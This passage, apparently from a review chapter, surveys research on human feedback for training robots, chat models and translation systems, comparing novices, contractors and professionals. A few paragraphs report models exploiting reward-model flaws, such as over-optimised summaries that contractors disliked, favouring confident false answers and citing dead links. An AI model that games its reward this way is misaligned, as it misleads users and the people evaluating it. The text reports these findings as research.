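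The ranker needs to know the goal and see which attempt came closer to it, but doesn't need to know how to do better or what a good attempt would look like. Brown and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could do this by showing crowdworkers pairs of videos of the programs' attempts at eight games, with a short description of each game's aim. They took the majority answer among six workers. With these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games, compared with seven when the rankings came from the true scores.

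| Game | Pairs the crowd ranked correctly | Best demonstration | T-REX with the crowd's ranking | T-REX with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 0 | 587 |

More accurate rankings did not reliably produce better players. The crowd got over a third of the Beam Rider pairs wrong, yet T-REX did as well as it did with a perfect ranking. In Pong, a much more accurate ranking produced a worse player than the best demonstration. The kind of mistake probably matters as well as the number, though luck may also play a part, since each result is the best of three runs. In a separate test with a simulated robot, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring attempts in the ranking and found little harm until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. These swaps create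 random errors between attempts of similar quality, so the test doesn't cover errors that judges share.

The Enduro result is odd because contractors in the earlier study had taught the game so successfully. Those contractors had played Enduro and knew to reward passing cars. They also judged clips of a second or two, in which a pass is easy to see. The crowdworkers instead compared whole attempts by programs that were all bad at the game. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

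Attempts can sometimes be ranked without a human judge. Brown and colleagues also sorted a learning program's attempts by date, assuming it was improving, and for two of the three simulated robots the result always beat the best demonstration. A novice who improves with practice could provide such a ranking without anyone having to judge the attempts. But the program was improving because it had access to its true score, and a person who repeats the same mistake every day would produce a ranking with no useful information.

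### Corrections that arrive too late

Correcting a robot demands more than ranking its behavior, because the person has to show what it should have done at each moment. In one common method, a robot car drives itself while a person turns a steering wheel, which doesn't control the car, to show where it should go. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) point out in *MIND MELD* that such methods can struggle with imperfect teachers, and propose learning how each teacher errs and undoing the error. Their method is a special case of the algorithms that estimate a teacher's skill.

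*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) describes the first experiment with the method, in which 34 people were asked to correct 12 recorded drives in a simulator. The car was supposed to reach an orange ball, and a path-planning program calculated the right wheel position at every moment. Some people steered too late and others too early, and some turned the wheel too far or not far enough. A neural network used a stretch of each person's steering and a short numerical summary of that person's habits to predict how far the wheel was from the right position. Subtracting the predicted error improved the corrections by 63% on a drive that the network had not been trained on.

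Each person's mistakes are consistent, but they differ from one person to the next. One person steers late every time, so asking him again doesn't help, and another may steer early. Combining their answers might cancel some of the error, but a designer who knows each person's habit can adjust that person's corrections individually. Learning those habits requires somebody to supply the right answers for the practice drives. The method is therefore useful only if people keep the same habits on tasks where the right answers aren't known, as Schrum and colleagues assume.

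Asking about experience would not have replaced the practice drives. The summary of a person's habits correlated strongly with steering late or early (0.70) and with turning too far or too little (−0.69), but only weakly with experience of video games (0.19), virtual cars (0.24) or real ones (−0.25). None of the three correlations with experience was significant, but with 34 people, a modest link remains possible. The 2021 study also did not train a car on the corrections. In a later paper, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot uses what it has learned about a person's habits to coach that person instead.

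In more recent work, the person can take over the controls, so the robot does respond. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience corrected a robot arm that was learning to hang up a mug. Over three rounds of 25 attempts, the running share of the work in which each intervened fell from 16% to 12% for one operator, from 35% to 20% for another and from 16% to 15% for the third. This suggests that the robot improved under all three, but an operator who overlooks faults also intervenes less, so a falling share is convincing only if the robot also succeeds more often.

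## Generalist contractors who train language models

Anyone can see that a robot arm has failed when it drops a can, but a reader may need to know the subject to notice an error in a language model's fluent, confident prose. Even so, the laboratories that first trained chat assistants on human feedback relied on generalist contractors, paid annotators chosen for care and language ability rather than knowledge of a field. These contractors mostly compared model responses. Three projects from 2020 to 2022 established this practice, but they differed in who wrote the examples that the model learned from first.

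### Who wrote and who compared

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at the AI laboratory OpenAI trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). People who write long posts there often add a one-line summary, which gave the researchers free demonstrations. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts, each with its writer's summary. They then paid contractors to read a post and choose the better of two summaries, and collected 64,832 of these comparisons.

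A model trained only to imitate the posters' summaries wrote about as well as the posters did. Contractors gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 20% of the model's summaries and 23% of the posters'. They gave the top score to 45% of the summaries from a second model, which was also trained to score well on a reward model learned from the comparisons.

This wasn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the posters wrote their summaries quickly for other Reddit users and had never seen the researchers' instructions. In a fair test, the contractors would have spent as many hours writing summaries as they had spent comparing them. Stiennon and colleagues rejected this as "prohibitively expensive". The comparisons had already taken thousands of hours, or about two minutes or more per pair, including time for the contractors to note what each summary seemed to mean before they saw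 the post. A contractor has to read the post in either case, and the summaries were at most 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so writing one might not take much longer. The main obstacle was having to pay for that many hours again.

Two years later, OpenAI wanted a model that could follow almost any written instruction, but it had no free supply of good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors both to write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and to rank the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. They called the resulting model InstructGPT.

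Ranking several answers gives more information per answer read than comparing two. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs for the reward model. Many of these pairs are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, it follows that A beats C. A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 unrelated comparisons could carry but far more than the single bit from one pair.

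InstructGPT is also the best evidence from these projects that people's comparisons can improve a model beyond what their demonstrations alone achieve. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a model trained only on the demonstrations 73% of the time, and the same team had supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. However, the comparisons were used in addition to the demonstrations and covered more prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data.

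In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory Anthropic used almost no human-written answers. They started with a model that behaved as if it had just read some example dialogues. Crowdworkers chatted with it and picked the better of two replies at each turn, making about 118,000 choices. In other conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of the two, making about 44,000 more choices.

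| Project | Who wrote the examples | Who compared | Agreement among contractors | Agreement between contractors and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Reddit users, about their own posts | Contractors | 72% | 73% overall, 77% on one subset |
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors | The same team | 73% | — |
| Helpful and harmless dialogues (2022) | Almost nobody | Crowdworkers | — | About 63% |

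### How far to trust the agreement rates

Two people who guess will agree half the time, so 77% is a little over halfway from guessing to perfect agreement, and 63% is about a quarter of the way.

Some of this difference probably comes from how the researchers managed the work. In an earlier OpenAI project, contractors had preferred summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave every contractor paid training. For some practice pairs, the contractor immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by how well they wrote in a sample of their conversations, not by their choices, because they guessed that good writers would also be good judges. The tasks differed too,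 since an open conversation leaves more room for taste than a summary does.

The summary data allow a rough test of whether the contractors' mistakes were random. A single contractor agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority answer of three contractors who judged the same pair agreed 77% of the time. If all the mistakes were independent and all the pairs equally hard, two people who agree 72% of the time would each be right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time, which is very close to the actual figure.

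Two other results suggest a lot of random error. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the contractors with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model. At Anthropic, the largest model trained on the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, presumably because it had averaged over many people's mistakes.

All of these tests judge contractors against the researchers' opinions, so they miss any mistakes the two groups share, and OpenAI's training was meant to make contractors judge as the researchers did. The researchers' opinions were also not very consistent. They agreed with each other on only 73% of the summary pairs, although this rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons.

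In the InstructGPT study, contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, so the high agreement is weak evidence of how generalists would handle questions about drug doses or contract law.

### Uneven writing and steadier judgement

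Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) defended this division of labour in *Llama 2*, arguing that annotators' writing varies widely while their comparisons stay usable. Uneven writing matters because a model that learns by imitation also imitates the poor demonstrations, as Stiennon and colleagues point out. In a comparison, a poor answer can still be useful as the rejected answer.

Ouyang and colleagues collected almost exactly the data needed to test the argument when they screened their contractors. Each candidate ranked some of the model's answers, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings. Each candidate also replied to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7. If the writing grades varied widely and weak writers still ranked answers well, that would be good evidence for the argument.

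But Ouyang and colleagues used the scores to choose whom to hire, with approximate cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6. The people who trained InstructGPT had therefore done well at both. Their success can't show that poor writers make good judges, because the screening was meant to keep poor writers out. The conjecture at Anthropic assumes that the two skills go together, which is the opposite of what the argument requires.

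There is better evidence that contractors can find fault with text by professionals. Stiennon and colleagues also had them rate summaries of news articles, for which the usual references are the highlights that news sites publish. Contractors gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged. The researchers were surprised and checked 143 of the judgements. In 20 of them, the contractor had preferred the three sentences by at least three points, and had sound reasons. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point, often because the editor had assumed readers would see the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

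The contractors did not need to know the subject for this, because they could check each summary against the article. They also needed no special knowledge to make corrections. When contractors edited summaries to improve them, other contractors preferred the edited version about 85% of the time, without knowing which version it was. Summarising suits generalists unusually well in this respect, because the article contains nearly everything they need.

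An open conversation has no such text to check against. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write high-quality assistant replies, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time. The model may have written better than the professionals, or it may only have learned the crowdworkers' taste, since the researchers had trained it to produce replies that crowdworkers choose and the writers had no such practice. Bai and colleagues warn against reading the result as a measure of performance on real tasks.

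### Faults that contractors share

In the clearest shared error in these projects, crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that led nowhere. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest replies, but didn't expect them to check many facts. Anyone could have found the broken links by clicking them. If hardly anyone clicks, hiring more crowdworkers won't help, and a model trained on their choices will learn to include links whether or not they work.

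The reward model made a related mistake. In one test pair, a user asked how American presidential elections work. The better reply admitted ignorance and suggested a search. The worse one was a polished explanation that wrongly claimed there are 270 electors in all. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model strongly favoured the polished reply. In all three of its confident mistakes on this set of tests, it rated a thorough-sounding but misleading reply above an honest admission. Bai and colleagues wrote the election example themselves, and they suggest that the reward model may have failed because it had trained only on text from models. That is reasonable, but the crowdworkers' habit of not checking facts would produce the same mistake.

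Contractors can also share a fault that comes from their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to reward humility about uncertain matters. When the researchers asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the contractors tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned this. The contractors surely knew what would happen to the pumpkin, so hiring experts would not help with a fault like this, but rewriting the instructions might.

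The model trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries than the posters did, and length explains about a third of its advantage over pure imitation. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so preferring it is not necessarily a mistake. The edited summaries give a better test because a contractor had tried to improve each one.

| Type of edit | Other contractors preferred the edited summary | The reward model preferred it |
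|---|---|---|
| The edit made the summary longer | 89% | 89% |
| The edit made the summary shorter | 76% | 66% |

Contractors were less likely to recognise an improvement when it shortened the summary, though some of those edits may have been worse. The reward model trained on their judgements identified these improvements even less often, so its preference for longer summaries was stronger than the contractors' mild one.

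The contractors could at least see the effects when a model exploited a weakness like this. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained some models too hard against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the contractors' preferences. Further comparisons would expose that problem, but not a false statement that no contractor can recognise, however many rounds the researchers ran.

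Generalists' choices can still improve a model at a skill they lack. The Anthropic crowdworkers probably knew little programming, but training on their choices modestly improved the larger models' results on a test of writing Python code. The crowdworkers rarely discussed programming, so their choices probably taught the models to follow instructions better in general. Putting a few code examples in the prompt of a model without this training worked slightly better.

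### Choices, ratings and reasons

At OpenAI and Anthropic, usually only one person judged each pair of replies, but later researchers used more. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia had three to five contractors judge each pair. Each contractor rated both replies from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better reply, stated whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why.

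Raw agreement on these choices was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. The weighting makes a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" count for more than one between "slightly better" and "slightly worse". Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 when they also discarded the 22% of pairs where the answers averaged out to a tie.

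Most of this rise in agreement was bound to happen, because deleting the answers that disagree leaves answers that agree, even if people gave them carelessly. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of reliable data than they take it to be. The filter probably removes some confusing examples, though Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering their own data generally made the reward model less accurate.

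In this dataset, the same people gave ratings, choices and reasons for the same replies. Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each type of answer, starting from the same language model. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one reply is known to be better.

| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
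| Choices alone | 91.5 |
| Choices and how strong they were | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices and how strong they were | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by the choice | 88.1 |
| The same format without the reasons | 90.0 |

Ratings worked at least as well as choices here, whereas the school pupils who rated answers about fractions did no better than chance. One likely reason is that the contractors saw both replies while rating them, so they could compare them before being asked to, while the pupils saw one answer at a time. Choices still added information, because the contractors showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where they had given two replies the same helpfulness rating.

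The written reasons made the reward model worse. The contractors' reasons were not necessarily bad, because the last two rows come from a different kind of reward model, which writes out its verdict in words instead of producing a score. Training a model to imitate explanations may be a poor way to teach it to choose. Still, paying contractors extra to explain their choices may not improve the reward model.

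Better data seem to matter most when both replies are good. One part of RewardBench pairs a good reply with a great one. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on the Anthropic data of 2022 or on two other datasets got no more than 60% of these pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on HelpSteer2, the set of ratings that their own dataset extends, got more than 80%. Judging by the description of the contractors, Wang and colleagues had no experts either, so careful collection may account for much of the improvement. The datasets also contain replies from different language models, so it is hard to attribute all of the improvement to the contractors.

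### Practice without an answer key

If contractors became experts by doing the work, designers could start with novices and wait for them to improve. Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, but they had also changed who was working on it. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) kept the same 25 people and had them label the same texts at the beginning and end.

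The texts were AI-written dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager. Annotators identified which of 20 techniques the person was using, such as flattery or showing disappointment to make the teenager feel guilty. They also described in their own words the person's intentions, the teenager's reactions and the possible consequences. The experts were five psychologists and five communication specialists, who qualified by profession, not by a test. The 15 non-experts were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

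Markiewicz and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Measure | Experts, before | Experts, after | Non-experts, before | Non-experts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the techniques | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Intentions listed per dialogue | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |

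Practice did not bring the non-experts closer to the experts on any of these measures. The experts' gain in agreement was small, and the change across all 25 people was not statistically significant. The gain in what the experts wrote, the part of the task that resembles a demonstration, was larger and clearly significant. At the start, the non-experts listed slightly more consequences than the experts, so a designer who tested everyone only once would have missed the difference. A longer list isn't necessarily better, though Markiewicz and colleagues also found that later answers tended to be broader and more detailed in every group.

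The gap in agreement has another possible explanation. One person from each of the five groups labelled each dialogue, so agreement among non-experts meant agreement between a teacher, a parent and an adolescent, who may see the same conversation differently for reasons unrelated to skill. But when the non-experts labelled the same dialogues again, they also agreed less with their own earlier answers than the experts did (0.394, compared with 0.514).

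The average certainty rating rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. The increase was significant in every group, including among people whose agreement hadn't changed. The average time per dialogue fell about 11%, from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, though people may well have been quicker because they had already seen the texts. A designer who judged progress by speed and confidence would conclude that the non-experts had learned the task.

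There was no answer key, so Markiewicz and colleagues tested the labels by using them to train language models. Thirty examples from the final round gave a score of 0.536, compared with 0.521 for thirty from the first round. They attribute the higher score to better data. However, the test labels came from the same annotators midway through the project. The researchers had held a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first round, so only the middle and final rounds benefited from it. The final labels may have scored higher partly because they followed the same conventions as the test labels.

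Nobody in this project told the annotators which of their answers were wrong, and perhaps nobody could for a subjective task. From the first day, researchers corrected the contractors who compared Reddit summaries. A non-expert could easily learn more from such training than from 175 dialogues without feedback, but would learn the researchers' standard, including any mistakes in it.

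## Translation: novices and professionals writing, correcting and comparing

Studying translators is a better way to test the effect of practice than studying the annotators who labelled those dialogues, because many translators have done the same job for years and anyone who knows both languages can check their work against the original. All three requests also match routine translation tasks. Translating from scratch is a demonstration, picking the better of two translations is a comparison, and the usual form of correction is post-editing, in which a translator repairs a machine translation.

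### Students against professionals

Daems (2016), in *A translation robot for each translator?*, compared ten master's students at Ghent University with 13 professional translators at translating from scratch and at post-editing. The students had passed their final examination in English translation, and all but one of the professionals had worked full-time for at least five years. Each person translated four passages of about 150 words from English newspaper articles into Dutch, and post-edited Google's translations of four more. Two of the researchers marked the errors in the finished texts and weighted them by seriousness, so that a typo counted 1 and a contradiction 4. They kept only the errors they both agreed on.

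Post-editing saved almost a second per word compared with translating from scratch, or roughly two minutes per passage, and the resulting texts were about as good. Students were slightly slower than professionals and had slightly worse error scores, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The overall scores don't show that the two groups made different kinds of errors. Daems found that professionals made fewer adequacy errors, which change the meaning of the original. The students' most common errors were shifts in meaning, while the professionals made many spelling mistakes when they translated from scratch. A spellchecker can remove a typo before a system learns from the translation, but it can't detect that a well-formed sentence has the wrong meaning. The professionals' translations were therefore probably more useful as demonstrations than their scores suggest. Post-editing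 seems to have helped both groups where they were weak, since shifts in meaning made up a smaller share of the students' errors and typos a much smaller share of the professionals'.

With groups of 10 and 13, the experiment was likely to detect only a large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. At that size, the average professional would outperform nearly nine in ten students. Even so, the difference in error scores came close to significance. The professionals probably weren't enormously better, but they may still have been better by enough to matter to an employer.

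The passages also suited the students. They covered subjects such as a blue whale's earwax and David Hockney's iPad paintings, and translating them took no specialist knowledge. Students train mostly on general texts like these, while many professionals work mainly on other kinds. The two groups might have differed more on a contract or a drug leaflet. They also had almost the same average score on a test of English vocabulary.

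Among the professionals, years of work had almost no relation to the number of errors, with correlations of −0.08 when translating from scratch and −0.17 when post-editing. The share of working time they spent on general texts had a strong negative correlation with errors, at −0.76 from scratch and −0.66 in post-editing, so specialists in these texts kept their advantage when they started from a machine's draft. The two people who produced the best texts spent 90% and 95% of their time on general texts.

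These figures are imprecise because they describe only 13 people. The true correlation behind −0.76 could plausibly be anywhere between −0.36 and −0.92, and the one behind −0.08 could be as strong as −0.60. It is also unclear whether specialising makes people better at general texts or people who are good at them get more of that work. In the study of wound photographs, specialisation added almost nothing once the researchers allowed for credentials, so it isn't a reliable sign of expertise in every field.

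### How a draft can make up for inexperience

If a machine's draft contains what novices don't know, they should do better at correcting than at writing. Guerberof Arenas, in *The Role of Professional Experience in Post-Editing*, tested this with 24 professional translators, who translated a software product's help pages and menus from English into Spanish. They translated some segments from scratch and corrected drafts of others. Each draft was either a machine translation or a stored human translation of a similar sentence that needed a small change, and the translators didn't know which. Guerberof Arenas grouped the translators by their answers to a questionnaire about experience, and three professional reviewers counted the errors. The table gives the estimated number of errors per translator.

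| Group | From scratch (749 words) | Correcting a machine translation (757 words) | Correcting a stored human translation (618 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two novices, both under 25 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Six translators with little or no post-editing experience | 12.9 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Eight translators with experience in every area | 11.8 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Eight translators with the most experience | 10.4 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

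Guerberof Arenas concludes that machine translation had a levelling effect. The novices made about 14 more errors than the most experienced group when they translated from scratch, but only about 5 more when they corrected machine translations. However, everyone made fewer errors with the machine drafts, some of which probably needed no change, and the relative gap narrowed only modestly. The novices made 2.4 times as many errors as the most experienced group from scratch and 1.9 times as many with the machine drafts. When they corrected stored human translations, they made 2.5 times as many, so those drafts did not narrow the relative gap.

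Terminology may explain the difference between the two kinds of draft. The novices often got terms wrong because they didn't check the client's glossary. The machine had learned from that client's earlier translations and glossaries, so many of its drafts probably contained the right terms already. The stored translations sometimes contained the wrong terms, and the novices accepted them. A good draft can therefore prevent the errors novices tend to make, but only if it doesn't contain those errors itself.

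The novices were also the fastest group, at an estimated 30 words a minute with the machine's drafts compared with 20 for the most experienced group. Guerberof Arenas thinks the novices saved time by skipping the glossary, but the differences in speed among the four groups were not statistically significant. The translators with little post-editing experience were the slowest both with the drafts and when translating from scratch, so they may type slowly or work carefully. The differences in errors were significant, but there were only two novices, which is a very weak basis for any claim about novices in general.

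### Experienced translators who change too much

A person correcting a draft can leave an error in place or change something that was already right. Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, counted both kinds of mistake. Ten experienced translators (more than five years of work) and ten novices (three years or less) corrected Google's Greek translations of two English educational texts. Their instructions were to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible and make no stylistic changes. The table gives the average number of words in each category for a text of about 140 words.

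| The machine's wording | What the translator did | Experienced | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a change | Corrected it | 26 | 17 |
| Needed a change | Changed it wrongly | 3 | 5 |
| Needed a change | Left it alone | 11 | 17 |
| Was fine | Changed it to something else acceptable | 8 | 4 |
| Was fine | Changed it wrongly | 3 | 4 |
| Was fine | Left it alone | 95 | 100 |

The experienced translators corrected about 65% of what needed correcting, and the novices about 44%. The novices failed mostly by leaving errors unchanged. When they changed a faulty word, they got it right 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the experienced group.

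The experienced translators made about twice as many needless changes as the less experienced ones, despite the instructions. They also typed more (453 keystrokes per text versus 318) but finished sooner (7.2 minutes versus 8.8). One professional translator with ten years of experience judged which changes were necessary. A judge who shared the experienced group's taste would have counted too few of that group's changes as needless, so the judge's taste probably doesn't explain the overcorrection.

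How much overcorrection matters depends on what the system learns from the edit. If it imitates the corrected text, a needless synonym does little harm because the new word is also acceptable. If it learns that the corrected text is better than the original, it may learn one translator's taste as a standard of quality. If it uses the amount of editing to measure how bad the draft was, it will underrate its own good drafts. Novices' habit of leaving errors in place is more dangerous for imitation, because the system learns from each error as though a person had approved it.

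The difference may come from post-editing experience rather than years of work, since nine of the ten experienced translators had post-edited before and none of the novices had. Nobody could use a dictionary or the internet, which may also have hurt people with smaller vocabularies. Other researchers have reported similar differences in editing but mixed results on speed. Stasimioti and Sosoni describe an experiment by Moorkens and O'Brien in which nine professionals worked much faster than 35 students, who changed less of the machine's text. They also cite Nitzke, who found no significant difference in time or keystrokes between 12 professionals and 12 students. In a third study, by Schaeffer and colleagues, students who revised human translations corrected significantly fewer errors than professionals and took longer over each.

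Better machine translation may make the novices' task harder. The drafts in the Ghent experiment dated from January 2014, before Google switched to neural networks, while the Greek drafts came from a neural system. Stasimioti and Sosoni cite Yamada's observation that neural systems make errors like those of human translators, which are harder for novices to correct. A novice can easily see that a garbled sentence needs work but may not notice when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

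### How much time correction saves

The experiments involved short texts and a few dozen people, but *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed two and a half years of records from a translation company. The records covered 90 million words and 879 professional linguists in 11 language pairs, with no novice group. On average, the linguists processed 66% more words per hour when they post-edited than when they translated from scratch, or about 40% less time per word.

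Results varied widely around the average. Post-editing increased speed by 130% from French into English but reduced it by 7% from English into Swedish. From English into Polish, an average gain of 18% became a loss of 4% when Terribile removed extreme values, some of which were clearly recording errors. In the middle half of all jobs, linguists translated 330 to 820 words an hour from scratch and post-edited 530 to 1,440. Linguists' average speeds also varied more in post-editing than in translation, so a designer who wants to know how long corrections will take has to time the people who will do the work.

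The company tended to choose well-structured, repetitive texts for post-editing, so some of the time saved may be due to easier texts. The records also leave out pauses of more than two minutes, including time linguists spent on research. Terribile found that the amount of editing did not correlate strongly with speed. A translator may need several minutes to settle on one word, or a few seconds to retype a whole phrase. The amount of editing is therefore a poor guide to how much time and effort a correction took.

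A person can also be an expert in the subject of a text and a novice at translating it. Terribile cites an experiment by Temizöz in which 20 people worked on the English-to-Turkish translation of a 587-word technical text. In one arrangement, a professional translator post-edited the text and a subject expert revised the result. In the other, they swapped jobs. The subject experts post-edited slightly faster than the translators, at 546 words an hour compared with 498, but revised much more slowly, at 1,116 words an hour compared with 1,752. This may be because revision is a skill that translators practise and engineers don't, or because the subject experts found more to fix.

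### Marking an error without repairing it

An annotator can also mark an error without correcting it. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, paid ten students, eight of them studying translation or interpreting, to work on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. All were native German speakers with advanced English. Each student marked the wrong words in 100 sentences and corrected another 100. For a further 100, they could choose whether to mark or correct each sentence.

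Correcting a sentence took the students about five times as long as marking it, and on average 42 seconds longer, which suggests roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting. But the students were less consistent when they marked. Kreutzer and colleagues converted each answer into the share of words the student had marked or changed, then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Marking | Correcting |
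|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Agreement of each student with their own earlier answers | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sentences left untouched | 26% | 0.3% |

The last row suggests that overcorrection isn't limited to experienced professionals. When correcting, the students left only three sentences untouched and changed more than twice as many words as they marked. In one sentence, the machine had used the wrong German adjective for a "thick" forest. The student fixed the adjective but also replaced the plain verb "was" with a longer phrase that added nothing. The Greek novices behaved differently, perhaps because only they had instructions to keep as much of the machine's wording as they could.

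Correcting may therefore look more reliable than it is, because two students who both rewrite freely can agree on how much of a sentence to change. Students also missed some errors when correcting. In a talk about a program called cadnano, the machine translation changed the name to "Caboano", and the student left it. Kreutzer and colleagues noticed that such errors of meaning survived when the same sentence had more obvious faults.

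Marking also misses omissions, because there is no word to mark. When the machine left out "ordinarily" from a sentence about land that supports fish and wildlife, the annotation didn't show the omission. Students said they chose to correct when a sentence needed an extra word or a new order, and to mark when individual words were wrong. They chose marking 62% of the time, but six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

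A system learns less from a marking than from a good correction. Training on a correction makes every word of the repaired sentence more probable. Training on a marking makes the unmarked words more probable and the marked ones less probable, but doesn't show the system what should replace them. Kreutzer and colleagues still successfully fine-tuned a translation system with either kind of data, even though the students often disagreed on what to mark. Since marking takes a fifth of the time, it is the better use of an annotator's hours if each marked sentence improves the system more than a fifth as much as a corrected one.

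More recently, researchers have used a language model to correct translations. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), annotators mark the words they would change or delete, and these marks are included in the model's prompt. The instructions also tell annotators to mark any word they would move, so that the marks cover word order. Annotators can skip a sentence if they lack the knowledge to judge it, but this helps only when they realise they lack it.

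Kreutzer and colleagues had no professional group, so their experiment can't show whether marking reduces the expert's lead. The Greek results give some reason to doubt that it would. The novices left 17 faulty words alone and repaired only 5 wrongly, and marking would prevent only the wrong repairs. But they may have noticed some of the 17 and left them because they couldn't think of anything better. Novices could mark those errors for a model or an expert to repair.

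### Ranking human and machine translations

Companies use comparisons of translations to claim that machines have caught up with people. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft made this claim for news translated from Chinese into English, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested the claim with two professional translators and three non-experts, who were language-technology researchers with Chinese as their native language, advanced English and no translation qualifications. For each sentence, the evaluators ranked a professional's translation, Microsoft's and Google's. Toral and colleagues then turned the rankings into scores, much as Jones and Alcock did with calculus scripts. The table covers the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese.

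| Judges | Human translation | Microsoft | Google | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 | 0.25 |
| Non-experts | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 | 0.13 |

Both groups ranked the translations in the same order, but only the professionals put the human translation significantly ahead of Microsoft's. The gap between the two machine translations was 31% smaller in the non-experts' scores than in the professionals', while the gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was 63% smaller. More random errors alone should have shrunk both gaps by about the same proportion, so the non-experts seem to have had particular trouble with whatever separates a good machine translation from a human one. With only five judges, this evidence is only suggestive.

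The professionals didn't agree with each other much either, and they may need more than a single sentence to judge well. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reuses those ratings and adds an experiment in which other professionals chose between the human translation and Microsoft's. When they judged how well isolated sentences conveyed the meaning, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. With whole articles, they chose the human significantly more often, 52% of the time against 37% for the machine.

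In one article, Microsoft's system called the same Hong Kong festival the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A person who sees only the second sentence might not notice the mistake. Läubli and colleagues did not give whole articles to non-experts, so it remains unclear whether context would help them as much as it helps experts.

Results also depend on the language and the system. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes a similar test from English into German. The translators chose the human version slightly more often than the machine version (36.9% compared with 34.9%), while the non-translators chose the machine version more often (42.3% compared with 36.7%). Neither difference was significant, though all three non-translators favoured the machine version.

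### When crowd workers put the machine first

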